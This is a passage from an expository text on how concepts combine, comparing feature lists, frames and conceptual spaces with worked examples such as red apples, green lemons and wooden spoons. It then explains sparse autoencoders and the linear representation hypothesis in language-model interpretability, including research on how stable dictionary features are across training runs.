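
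That conclusion depends on treating typicality as a degree of truth. Pina could be an atypical zebra and still fully a zebra, just as crimson is fully red. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, point out that the conclusion also assumes people rate "zebra" and "polka-dot zebra" on the same scale. A rating of 0.97 might only mean that no polka-dot zebra is much more typical than Pina. The argument works well against fuzzy logic as a theory of typicality, but defenders of prototypes can accept it if they find a better rule for combining prototypes.

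### Changing one attribute

In *Combining Prototypes*, Smith, Osherson and colleagues (1988) proposed such a rule, the selective modification model. They represent a noun's prototype as a frame. Each value in the frame has a number of votes, which measure how salient it is, and each attribute has a diagnosticity, which measures how well it distinguishes the category from its rivals.

An adjective such as "red" selects one attribute of the noun, moves all of that attribute's votes to the value named by the adjective, and raises the attribute's diagnosticity. The higher diagnosticity makes sense because apples contrast with fruits such as oranges, which differ from them in several ways, while red apples contrast with apples of other colours.

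This is how Smith and colleagues represent *apple*, *red apple* and one particular red apple:

| Attribute | Votes in *apple* | Votes in *red apple* | Votes for the particular apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | red 25, green 5 | red 30 | red 30 |
| Shape | round 15, cylindrical 5 | round 15, cylindrical 5 | round 20 |
| Texture | smooth 25, rough 5 | smooth 25, rough 5 | smooth 30 |

Shape has a diagnosticity of 0.5 and texture 0.25. Colour has 1 in *apple*, which doubles to 2 in *red apple*. To find how typical the fruit is, the model applies Tversky's contrast model, counting every vote as a feature. For each attribute, it subtracts the votes that only the prototype has and those that only the fruit has from the votes they share, then multiplies the result by the diagnosticity:

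As an apple: 1 × (25 − 5 − 5) + 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 21.25

As a red apple: 2 × (30 − 0 − 0) + 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 66.25

The same calculation for a brown apple, identical except in colour, completes the comparison:

| | As an apple | As a red apple | As a brown apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 21.25 | 66.25 | −113.75 |
| Brown apple | −53.75 | −113.75 | 66.25 |

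Each fruit can be a better example of the combination than of the noun, which the fuzzy rule did not allow. The brown apple gains 120 points and the red one only 45. This matches Smith and Osherson's earlier finding that the improvement is greater when the adjective names an unlikely value. Doubling the diagnosticity was arbitrary, but the pattern does not depend on it. If colour keeps a diagnosticity of 1, the gains are 90 and 15.

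Smith and colleagues then replaced the invented votes with data. Thirty students listed properties of 15 fruits, and another thirty listed properties of 15 vegetables. They set each property's votes to the number of students who mentioned it, and measured an attribute's diagnosticity by how well it separated the fruits from the vegetables. Thirty more students rated from 0 to 10 how good an example each item was of *fruit* or *vegetable*, alone and combined with "red", "white", "round" and "long". Cauliflower scored 7.37 as a vegetable, 9.04 as a white vegetable and 0.17 as a red one.

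The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged about 0.70 over all ten concepts and 0.88 for the four vegetable combinations. The model did badly on white fruit and long fruit. Smith and colleagues attribute this to their choice of items, because 11 of the 15 fruits scored below 2 on each of these concepts, leaving little variation to predict. The three best white fruits were also coconut, apple and pear, which are white inside, whereas the model used outside colour. These explanations are reasonable. However, the researchers fitted four parameters to the ratings, including the increase in diagnosticity, which was 4.21 times for fruit and 8.36 times for vegetables. The model does not explain why an adjective should matter twice as much for vegetables.

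Combining concepts requires attributes, as Smith and colleagues show with the example of *nonred fruit*. To recognize a blueberry as a nonred fruit, people have to know that "blue" is an alternative to "red" and "round" is not. A plain feature list leaves this information out. Petersen, in *Frames for sortal, relational, and functional concepts*, similarly says that a theory of frames should explain why "red", "big" and "sweet" change different attributes of an apple.

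### Wooden spoons and green lemons

The selective modification model assumes that an adjective changes only its own attribute. Medin and Shoben tested this with 20 nouns, each paired with two sets of opposed adjectives. For *spoon* these were "wooden" and "metal", and "large" and "small". Twenty-five students rated how typical, for example, a wooden spoon was of spoons, of large spoons and of small spoons. The mean ratings for the combinations were:

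| | Wooden | Metal |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 7.14 | 4.68 |
| Small | 2.44 | 7.44 |

If "large" changes only the votes for size, it affects a wooden spoon and a metal spoon equally. Whichever is the better example of a small spoon should then also be the better example of a large spoon. The ratings show the opposite, because people expect wooden spoons to be large. Medin and Shoben found violations of this kind for 19 of the 20 nouns. They also derived six predictions about the order of the ratings for each noun. The students' answers violated 63% of these predictions, more than the 50% expected from random answers.

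Medin and Shoben deliberately looked for attributes that go together, so 19 out of 20 does not measure how common the problem is. But other cases are easy to think of. For example, "pet" does not change every noun in the same way. Medin and Shoben suggest that pet fish tend to be smaller and more brightly coloured than other fish, whereas pet mice are almost certain to be white but are about as big as other mice.

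Smith and colleagues reply that wooden spoons are familiar, so people may remember that the ones they have seen were large. In that case, the ratings reveal little about how people combine concepts. Smith and colleagues also allow that a later process could make further changes, such as leading people to expect a brown apple to be shrivelled. Medin and Shoben think that people often work out such correlations by recalling examples, since storing every correlation would be a great burden. A bird's size alone might go with its colour, song, feet, migration and egg colour. Both sides therefore give remembered examples a role, and disagree mainly about whether recalling them is part of combining concepts. Ratings of unfamiliar phrases would be a better test of how people combine concepts.

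A frame can represent the correlations as constraints. According to Schurz and Vosgerau, in *Parameterised frames and conceptual spaces*, Corina Strößner and colleagues added constraints to the selective modification model in the form of conditional probabilities. We can use the same idea to explain why people expect a green lemon to be hard. Suppose that a tenth of lemons are unripe, and that:

| | Green | Hard |
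|---|---|---|
| Unripe lemons | 90% | 90% |
| Ripe lemons | 2% | 20% |

Before we know the colour, the probability that a lemon is hard is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The proportion of green lemons that are unripe is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.018), or 0.83. If colour affects our expectations about hardness only through ripeness, the probability that a green lemon is hard is 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.2, or about 0.78. "Green" therefore changes the expected ripeness and hardness as well as the colour, although the phrase mentions only colour.

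Probabilities of this kind may not explain all the effects of modifiers. People judge "Lambs are white" more likely to be true than "Norwegian lambs are white", though few of them can know anything specific about Norwegian lambs. The drop is smaller for "Fluffy lambs are white", where the modifier is typical of lambs. Strößner and Schurz attribute part of the effect to unconscious assumptions about communication. Perhaps a listener supposes that nobody would mention Norway unless it mattered. Experiments with such phrases may therefore partly measure how people interpret conversation as well as how they represent concepts.

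Another of Medin and Shoben's experiments suggests that properties also differ in how central they are. Being curved is equally true of bananas and boomerangs, but people consider it more important for boomerangs. Losing the curve makes a banana odd but may stop a boomerang from being a boomerang. Constraints could help frames represent this difference too, if the boomerang frame recorded that the curve affects how a boomerang flies.

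### Replacing a region

Gärdenfors (1995), in *Meanings as Conceptual Structures*, proposes conceptual spaces as a central tool for representing meaning, so his model needs a rule for phrases. The simplest rule is to represent a phrase by the overlap between the regions of its two concepts. Suppose that zebras occupy the interval from 0 to 10 on some scale, and polka-dot things the interval from 8 to 18. Pina, at 9, is 4 away from the centre of each interval but exactly at the centre of their overlap. She is therefore an atypical zebra, an atypical polka-dot thing and a perfect polka-dot zebra, which is the result Lieto and colleagues want.

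Geometry alone does not solve the problem. Hampton notes in *Concepts as Prototypes* that Osherson and Smith's formal version of prototype theory already included a similarity space. The difference is that typicality is now the distance from the centre of the combined concept's region, instead of the lower of the typicality values for the two original concepts.

Overlap does not work for every phrase. Frixione and Lieto (2014), in *Towards an Extended Model of Conceptual Representations in Formal Ontologies*, mention Gärdenfors's example of a red face, which is not exactly red. Red wine is similar, since its colour is often closer to purple than to a typical red. Gärdenfors's rule first fits the modifier's region to the range of values that the noun allows, then replaces the noun's region in the relevant domain with the fitted region. Wines range from pale yellow to dark purple, and "red"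 selects the part of that smaller range that corresponds to red among colours in general.

Frixione and Lieto describe how Benjamin Adams and Martin Raubal handle "warm Swedish vacation" and "warm California vacation" by projecting the region for "warm" onto each climate. If "warm" means the top third of a range running from *L* to *H*, the projected region is

from *L* + ⅔(*H* − *L*) to *H*

Suppose that temperatures run from 10 to 25°C on a Swedish vacation and from 15 to 39°C on a Californian one. If "warm" means the top third of the range, it covers 20 to 25°C in Sweden and 31 to 39°C in California, so a day at 22°C is warm in Sweden and cool in California. This rule explains how one word can apply to different ranges without having a separate meaning for each noun it modifies.

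The phrase "stone lion" is harder to handle, because replacing only the lion's material with stone would leave an animal that still eats and roars. Gärdenfors answers that stone is not alive, and that domains such as behaviour and sound apply only to living lions, so the phrase keeps little more than the shape. This is a sensible account of how people interpret the phrase, but it does not follow from the replacement rule alone. It also requires a constraint between domains, specifying which ones depend on being alive, and a frame would need the same constraint.

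Replacement can also discard useful correlations. In the chapter on conceptual spaces, we represented lemons by two overlapping boxes, one for less ripe lemons (ripeness 0 to 6, greenness 4 to 8) and one for riper lemons (ripeness 4 to 10, greenness 1 to 5). If "green" means a greenness of 6 or more, it overlaps only with the box for less ripe lemons, so taking the overlap correctly limits a green lemon's ripeness to 6 or less. If we instead replaced the lemon's whole colour region with "green" and kept its ripeness region unchanged, a green lemon could be fully ripe. For a blue lemon there is no overlap, so we can only use replacement. A complete rule would therefore have to specify when to use each operation. The choice cannot depend only on whether the regions overlap, as in the case of red wine, where they do overlap because some wines are red in the ordinary sense.

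Tull and colleagues give this problem a precise form. They represent a fuzzy concept by a function that assigns each point a degree from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, the function is a product of separate functions for the domains:

*C*(*z*) = *C*₁(*z*₁) × *C*₂(*z*₂) × … × *C*ₙ(*z*ₙ)

If *C* has this form, fixing the greenness of a lemon multiplies the degree by the same number at every level of ripeness, so the ripeness that fits best stays the same. The function has to link the two domains to represent that a greener lemon is likely to be less ripe. A bell-shaped function can do this with a covariance term, and the quantum version of the model does it with entanglement, where the whole no longer splits into separate parts.

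Medin and Shoben's data on adjectives raise a different difficulty. They asked 46 students to choose the most similar pair from sets such as white, grey and black clouds. For clouds, 57% chose grey and black, but for hair only 27% did. The rest chose white and grey. If colour is the only domain that matters, the distances between these colours should not change with the noun. A defender of conceptual spaces could add domains for age and weather, because grey hair goes with white hair in old age and grey clouds go with black ones in storms. That would fit the answers, but it again relies on knowledge of how domains are connected.

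### Uncles and things above

So far, every phrase has described one thing by its own properties. But *uncle* describes a man by his relation to someone else, and *above* relates two things to each other. Ziem, in *FrameNet, Barsalou Frames and the Case of Associative Anaphora*, says that Barsalou's theory concentrates on concepts that describe a thing by its own properties, while FrameNet, a project in Berkeley, concentrates on relational concepts, particularly verbs. Petersen (2007) wanted a theory of frames that could describe all kinds of concepts.

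Her graphs can express *uncle* by extending the frame for *brother*, since a child's paternal uncle is the father's brother. The frame must also mark the father and the uncle as different (≠). Otherwise every father would be his own child's uncle, because he has the same parents as himself. A second frame would cover the mother's brothers. A feature list could record "is an uncle" or "has a nephew", but not whose uncle he is.

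A frame for *above* can have two attributes, UPPER and LOWER, whose values are the two things. These labels distinguish "the lemon is above the lime" from "the lime is above the lemon", even though both involve the same fruits.

In a conceptual space, one point represents one thing, so representing a relation requires a product of spaces in which one point represents a pair. For *above*, we need only the two heights, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The relation is the region where *h*₁ > *h*₂, which is half of a plane and therefore convex. If the lemon is higher than the lime and the lime is higher than the orange, it follows from their heights that the lemon is higher than the orange, whereas a frame with UPPER and LOWER needs an additional rule to draw this conclusion.

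Some relations do not fit as neatly. "Between" relates three things, so it needs a product of three spaces, and its region is not convex. Suppose three fruits are at heights 0, 1 and 10, so the second is between the others. It is also between them at heights 10, 1 and 0. But the midpoint of these two arrangements has heights 5, 1 and 5, which puts the second fruit below both of the others.

*Uncle* is harder because no ordinary quality of two men shows that one is the other's uncle. We could build suitable dimensions from a family tree by counting the steps up from a person to the nearest shared ancestor and then down to the relative. An uncle is two steps up and one down, a nephew is one up and two down, and a great-grandfather is three up and none down. With sex as a third dimension, uncles occupy a single point. But to calculate the coordinates, we first need a record of who everyone's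 parents are, which is the structure that the frame represents with arcs.

### Zenker's translation

Zenker argues that conceptual spaces can do everything that frames do for taxonomic knowledge, and more. He translates each component of a frame as follows (the citrus examples are ours):

| Frame | Conceptual space | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | One or more dimensions | COLOUR becomes a scale of greenness |
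| Value | A point or an interval | *Unripe* becomes ripeness from 0 to 3 |
| Constraint | An empty or thinly populated subregion | No lemons have ripeness 9 and greenness 8 |
| Structural invariant | A correlation between dimensions | Greenness falls as ripeness rises |

The translation gives values such as *small*, *medium* and *large* an order, which a basic frame lacks. Scales are especially useful for exact constraints. If greenness fell steadily from 7 in completely unripe lemons to 2 in completely ripe ones, a space could represent this as the line greenness = 7 − ripeness/2. A frame with words for values would need a separate rule for every stage of ripening. Zenker treats scientific laws as constraints of this kind, such as force = mass × acceleration in the space of Newtonian mechanics, which uses eight dimensions to describe an object (three of space, one of time, three of force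 and one of mass). He criticizes an earlier frame of nineteenth-century electrodynamics for attaching the laws to different combinations of values, such as a moving magnet and a conductor at rest, without explaining where the laws came from.

His treatment of constraints is less convincing. A region can be empty because nothing could be there or because nothing happens to be there. The region for birds with webbed feet and pointed beaks looked empty until ornithologists learned of the screamer, but Ray's frame had excluded such birds. A space that records only where known birds lie would not distinguish Ray's assumption from a gap in the collection. We could mark some regions as forbidden, but that would add the constraint to the space instead of recovering it from the geometry.

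Structural invariants do not translate well either. For example, a bird's legs do not attach to its neck. This is a fact about how parts fit together, and it is unclear which two quality dimensions would have to be correlated to express it.

### Distances between birds

Zenker illustrates the advantage of spaces with the bird taxonomy of Carl Sundevall, the nineteenth-century ornithologist whose system made room for the screamer. Three of its groups differ on five attributes:

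| | Natatores (swans, geese, ducks) | Grallatores (herons, screamers, storks) | Gallinae (chickens, turkeys, quails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | round | pointed | pointed |
| Plumage | dense | dense | coarse |
| Feathering | absent | absent | present |
| Leg covering | skinned | skinned | scutate (covered with plates) |
| Foot | webbed | webbed | clawed |

If we code the two values of each attribute as 0 and 1, the city-block distance between two groups is the number of attributes on which they differ:

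- Natatores to Grallatores: 1
- Grallatores to Gallinae: 4
- Natatores to Gallinae: 5

Since 1 + 4 = 5, the Grallatores lie between the other two groups, as we might expect of birds with a duck's feet and a chicken's beak.

According to Zenker, neither lists nor frames provide a notion of difference as geometric distance, and anyone who measures taxonomic difference this way is already using a conceptual space. But we got these distances by counting mismatches in a table, and we could have done the same with feature lists. Counting the features that only one of two things has is a special case of the contrast model, and the result satisfies all the axioms of distance. If Zenker calls every such count an implicit conceptual space, his claim is true by definition and doesn't show that lists lack anything.

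His point is stronger for attributes with more than two ordered values, because counting mismatches ignores their order. Sundevall's attributes in this example have only two values each, so the conceptual space has no such advantage. Zenker acknowledges that binary features limit how informative the distances can be.

The distances leave out the constraints between attributes that the frame includes. Chen found constraints in Sundevall's taxonomy between foot and plumage and between foot and leg covering. If these three attributes always change together, counting each separately may count one difference three times. Treating them as a single attribute changes the distances from 1, 4 and 5 to 1, 2 and 3, which puts the Grallatores much closer to the Gallinae relative to the other distances. The constraints are a reason to consider the second calculation, but a theorist would still have to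 decide which is better.

Comparing distances before and after a taxonomy changes is harder still. Gadow's later taxonomy uses only one of these five attributes, so we would need a way to compare positions in two different spaces to say whether screamers had moved closer to ducks. Zenker lists the kinds of change that such a measure should account for, including new laws, changes of scale, and added or deleted dimensions, but does not define the measure.

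### What the translation loses

Schurz and Vosgerau object that Zenker's translation ignores recursion, which lets the value of an attribute have attributes of its own. They also reject his suggestion that frames handle exact quantities poorly, since later work on frames has included quantitative attributes. They think neither model is likely to be superior for every purpose.

Translating the lemon frame into a conceptual space shows what recursion adds. PEEL and FLESH each have a COLOUR, so the space needs separate dimensions for peel colour and flesh colour. This works for any finite frame, because each path through the frame can become a dimension. But the frame uses the same attribute, COLOUR, in both places, while the space has two sets of dimensions. Someone who learns that white and grey are similar in peel should not have to learn it again for flesh. We can copy the structure of the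 colour domain from one set to the other, but the dimensions alone do not record that both sets measure colour, so we have to add that information.

The number of dimensions can also grow quickly. If a thing has three parts, each with three subparts, and each subpart has three attributes, the space needs 27 dimensions. Many of these will be meaningless for other things, as engine temperature is for a lemon.

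Shared parts are an even clearer problem. In Petersen's lollipop frame, the body and the stick share a single factory node. In a space, we could give the body's factory and the stick's factory the same coordinates for qualities such as size, age and location in a country. Yet two different factories might match on all of these qualities, so equal coordinates don't establish that the body and the stick share one factory. We could add a serial number for each factory as a dimension, but the distances between serial numbers would not be useful, because factory 12 need not be more like factory 13 than like factory 90.

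Zenker's translation works for the case he emphasizes, a taxonomy in which each group has one value for each of a few attributes, but not for frames in general. This limits his conclusion that conceptual spaces keep the merits of frames, because representing parts and relations is among the main reasons for using frames.

### Hybrid models

A theorist can combine formats instead of translating everything into one. Schurz and Vosgerau describe a proposal by Strößner to use conceptual spaces inside frames. The frame supplies the attributes and their arrangement, and each value is a point or region in a suitable space. For our unripe lemon, the frame would keep separate arcs for PEEL and FLESH, each with a COLOUR, but both colours would be regions in the same colour domain. The model would then represent pale green as close to yellow wherever it occurs.

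Strößner also uses spaces to refine constraints, such as the dependencies Barsalou described between a car's power, size and price. A theorist can give a probability for every combination of power and price instead of writing that powerful cars tend to be expensive. Schurz and Vosgerau suggest that this information could look like a scatterplot, with points packed more densely around likely combinations. This would combine well with selective modification, because "cheap car" could shift the expected power by an amount that depends on how cheap the car is, and the frame would show which attributes the change affects.

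Frixione and Lieto instead use a description logic for facts without exceptions and a second component, which can be a conceptual space, for typical information. In their example, the logical component represents dogs as mammals that may or may not have a tail. It leaves the number of legs open because some dogs have lost one. The second component represents a typical dog, with a tail and four legs. Conclusions from the second component can add to what the logic implies but can never contradict it, so a three-legged dog causes no inconsistency.

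Lieto and colleagues connect this division with dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. The conceptual space would be used to recognize Fido as a dog because he barks and wags his tail, and the symbolic component to work out where *dog* belongs in a hierarchy of concepts. They report that researchers have built systems on this plan and connected them to cognitive architectures, which are general computer models of how a mind is organized. A working system shows that the components can work together, but it is not evidence that people divide the tasks the same way.

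The division also causes problems for some combinations. If the logical component defines *stone lion* as a lion made of stone, it implies that a stone lion is a mammal. If it also states that no mammal is made of stone, it implies that stone lions cannot exist. The typical component cannot correct this, because its conclusions may not contradict the logical component. The designer would have to recognize in advance that "stone" does not restrict *lion* in the way that "green" restricts *lemon*.

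Frixione and Lieto also expect different parts of a large system to have their own local spaces, because one global space for all concepts seems implausible. They are probably right, but expectations about wooden spoons and green lemons depend on connections between domains. If those domains are in different local spaces, something else has to store the connections. In Strößner's proposal, a frame can store them, because it can contain constraints between any of its attributes.

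### The three models compared

In the table below, "direct" means the model already has a suitable component, "added" means it needs the extra component named, and "no" means it cannot represent the information without becoming a different kind of model. The entries assume a plain feature list, a frame with words as values, and a conceptual space with convex regions.

| What people know | Feature list | Frame | Conceptual space |
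|---|---|---|---|
| Some members are more typical than others | Added: weights | Added: votes or weights | Direct |
| Green and yellow are alternative colours | Added: a rule for each pair | Direct | Direct |
| Medium is between small and large | Added: ordered cuts and rules | Added: scales | Direct |
| Green lemons are usually unripe | Added: combined features | Direct | Added: correlations or non-convex regions |
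| "Green" replaces "yellow" in *green lemon* | No | Direct | Direct |
| The peel and the flesh each have a colour | Added: a feature for each part and colour | Direct | Added: a copy of the domain for each part |
| The lemon is above the lime | No | Direct | Added: a product of spaces |
| One factory made both parts | No | Direct | No |

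## Feature lists in neural networks: directions and sparse dictionaries

Researchers interpreting neural networks often describe a network's activations as a sum of directions, one for each concept, which closely resembles a weighted feature list. The network may store its concepts that way, or the list may be an artifact of a tool that turns any input into a list.

### Activation space and directions

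A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a row of numbers called its activation. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, has activations with 3,072 numbers.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of directions that each stand for one concept:

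**h** = *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + *a*ₙ**d**ₙ

Here **h** is the activation, each **d**ᵢ is a direction of length 1, and *a*ᵢ is how strongly concept *i* is present. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that, on this hypothesis, linear calculations are enough to read a concept's value from an activation and to change it.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, restates a stricter definition from Park and colleagues (2024). A direction represents "green" if adding any amount of it to an activation raises the probability of "green" without changing the probability of any attribute that can vary independently of "green".

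The idea is older than today's language models. Word2vec, a 2013 method, gave each word a single vector. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) recall in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* that the cosine similarity of two such vectors (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) tracked how similar the words were in meaning, and that some directions corresponded to gender or nationality.

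Suppose an activation space has only two dimensions, with "green" as the direction (1, 0) and "sour" as (0.6, 0.8). An unripe lemon with a strength of 5 on each has the activation 5 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4). Its dot product with "green" is 8 instead of 5, because "sour" points partly the same way. A space with *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than *d* concepts in it cannot avoid some interference of this kind. Researchers call representing more concepts than dimensions "superposition".

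### How a sparse autoencoder works

The hypothesis does not tell us which directions a network uses. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that looks for them without labels, by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few dictionary features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out the usual steps:

- The encoder calculates a strength for every dictionary feature, **z** = σ(*W*₁**h** + **b**₁). In the basic version, σ replaces negative numbers with 0.
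- The decoder adds up the dictionary features in proportion to their strengths, **ĥ** = *W*₂**z** + **b**₂. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one dictionary feature.
- Training adjusts *W*₁, *W*₂, **b**₁ and **b**₂ to reduce the loss, |**h** − **ĥ**|² + α*R*(**z**). The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The second is a sparsity penalty, and in the basic version *R* simply adds up the strengths.

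For our unripe lemon, a dictionary of three features could work like this, with **b**₁ and **b**₂ at zero:

| Dictionary feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Result for (8, 4) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 5 | 5 |
| Sour | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 5 | 5 |
| Large | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −4 | 0 |

The encoder weights for "green" differ from its direction because they have to subtract the part that comes from "sour". The decoder returns exactly (8, 4), so with α = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the encoder left out "green", the penalty would fall by 0.5, but the decoder would return (3, 4), with a squared error of 25.

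The penalty also affects which concepts end up in the dictionary. A single feature pointing at (8, 4) would need a strength of 8.9, while "green" and "sour" together need a total of 10. If green things were nearly always sour, training could therefore favour one feature for "green and sour", even if the network handled the two properties separately.

Other versions keep the list short without the penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest strengths, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a minimum strength for each dictionary feature.

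### How far the result is a feature list

Suppose that a later part of the network decides whether a fruit is a lemon by taking the dot product of the activation with some weights **w** and comparing the result with a threshold. If the autoencoder reproduces the activation well and **b**₂ is zero, then

**w** · **h** ≈ *z*₁(**w** · **d**₁) + *z*₂(**w** · **d**₂) + … + *z*ₙ(**w** · **d**ₙ)

This is the weighted rule for feature lists, where **w** · **d**ᵢ is the weight of feature *i*. The strengths are graded, whereas the earlier lists allowed only 0 or 1. But a category whose members have either both of two features or neither still needs an entry for the combination, and nothing in the list indicates that "green" and "yellow" are both colours.

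The likeness fails when we compare two things. Take one fruit whose only dictionary feature is "green", with a strength of 5, and another whose only one is "sour", also 5. As lists they share nothing. As activations they are (5, 0) and (3, 4), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. In general,

**h** · **h**′ = sum of *z*ᵢ*z*′ⱼ(**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ) over every pair *i*, *j*

This reduces to the features that both things have only if all the directions are perpendicular. Otherwise, every pair of different entries also contributes, by an amount that depends on the angle between their directions. A printed list of labels and strengths leaves those angles out.

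Kozlowski and Boutyline tested whether such angles reflect meaning. They built 32 "semantic axes" in Llama models, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, by averaging the differences between the activations for ten pairs of antonyms. They compared the positions of 360 words on these axes with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8, depending on the axis. The angles between the axes also predicted which scales were correlated in people's ratings. The first three components explained more than 45% of the axes' variance in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter one, whereas any three would have explained about 9% if the axes had been perpendicular.

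This is good evidence against treating directions as unrelated entries, though the researchers derived these directions from antonyms they chose, not from a sparse autoencoder. A defender of lists could also reply that these directions are not basic. If "beautiful" and "soft" are each the sum of a shared direction for "good" and an equally long, perpendicular direction of their own, their cosine similarity is 0.5. A longer list with "good" as a separate entry would then account for the angle. For this reply to work, someone would have to find the basic entries, and find the same ones each time.

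### Labels, detection and edits

If it is right to read an activation as a list of features, researchers can use the list to label, detect and edit concepts. They can label a dictionary feature by collecting the texts on which it is active and describing what those texts have in common, a task they now often give to another language model. They can then detect the concept in new text by checking whether the feature's strength is above zero. They can also edit the activation by setting a feature's strength to zero before decoding or by adding more of its direction.

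Sparse coding goes back to work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s. In 2023 two groups, one led by Trenton Bricken and the other by Hoagy Cunningham, applied sparse autoencoders to language models and reported dictionary features that people could interpret. By 2024, as Kozlowski and Boutyline recount, researchers had found directions for deception, refusal and sycophancy, and had begun to treat them as controls to adjust one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues mention later uses in debugging deployed networks and in finding candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetics.

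### One network, several dictionaries

Anyone who uses a dictionary to interpret a network would want a second training run to produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds.

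Gerasimov and colleagues measured how consistently each dictionary feature recurs across autoencoders. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 dictionary features, on the same layer of GPT-2, an older language model. They counted a feature as recurring in another dictionary if some direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. In their main setup, about 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The criterion is fairly lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 46°, and a stricter one leaves fewer stable features. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

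The result depends a good deal on the type of autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | Average active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The last two dictionaries reproduce the activations equally well, but the TopK dictionary has three times as many unstable features. Every row uses the same network, so these differences come from the dictionary method. *Aligned Training* (2026) traces part of the instability to the standard design, in which the encoder and decoder learn separately, so doubling a weight in one and halving the corresponding weight in the other leaves the output unchanged. Its alternative training method made dictionaries more similar across seeds.

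The unstable features also matter less to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Removing a set of stable features worsened its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. About 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases or broader meanings.

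The unstable features from different dictionaries lie in roughly the same subspace but divide it up differently, so they should not be dismissed as noise. To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every random seed. Directions learned for the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane. The experiment shows that this ambiguity is enough to cause instability, but does not prove that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

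Their most worrying comparison used a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Autoencoders trained on it still produced dictionary features whose automatic labels scored well. Few of these features recurred, so checking stability did expose the problem. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a network has a concept, and a label on a feature that recurs is better evidence. Even recurrence shows only that one kind of tool reliably finds the same direction in the activations. To show that the network uses the direction, a researcher has to change the activations along it and check whether the network's output changes.

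### Split features and weak steering

The number of entries also depends on the tool. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Leask and colleagues that a dictionary's features change with its size. An autoencoder with a larger dictionary can split "citrus" into separate entries for lemons, limes and oranges, and an interpreter can't tell from the loss which level the network works at. Bhalla and colleagues found dictionaries that divided some parts of a continuous concept more finely than necessary and covered other parts several times over. They attribute this to features tiling curved manifolds.

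Steering a model along one concept's direction often shifts other concepts too. Kozlowski and Boutyline, for example, added an axis such as beautiful–ugly to Llama models' activations for a word, then asked the models whether they associated that word more with "soft" or "hard". The added vector was 33% as long as the activation. The answers shifted on the untargeted scale, roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two axes. These side effects were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but the intended effects were too. The larger model therefore seems harder to steer in general, and its concepts are not necessarily more independent.

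Under Park and colleagues' strict definition, a side effect refutes a direction only if the two attributes can vary independently. People also rate beautiful things as softer, so a defender of the hypothesis can accept these results. The side effects are still a problem for an interpreter who wants to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering also fails because moving along a single dictionary feature can take an activation off its manifold.

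Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activation space, not a complete list of the features a network "truly" uses. That seems right, at least for TopK dictionaries. The network could still have some reliable directions, and the large share of stable features in GPT-2 suggests that it does.

### From directions to a hierarchy

Xiong's Lattice Representation Hypothesis, from March 2026, tries to recover more than a list. It starts from formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that turns a table of things and attributes into a hierarchy. A formal concept is a set of things paired with a set of attributes, such that the attributes are all those the things share and the things are all those that have the attributes. Our earlier table of binary citrus features gives five:

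| Things | Attributes they share |
|---|---|
| All four fruits | None |
| Lemon, lime, unripe lemon | Sour |
| Lime, unripe lemon | Green, sour |
| Orange | Large |
| None | Green, sour, large |

One concept comes under another in the hierarchy when its set of fruits is contained in the other's, so the green fruits come under the sour ones. A hierarchy built from a feature list has no concept for a category that the listed features don't pick out. There is no formal concept for *lemon*, for example, because the smallest one that includes both lemons also includes the lime.

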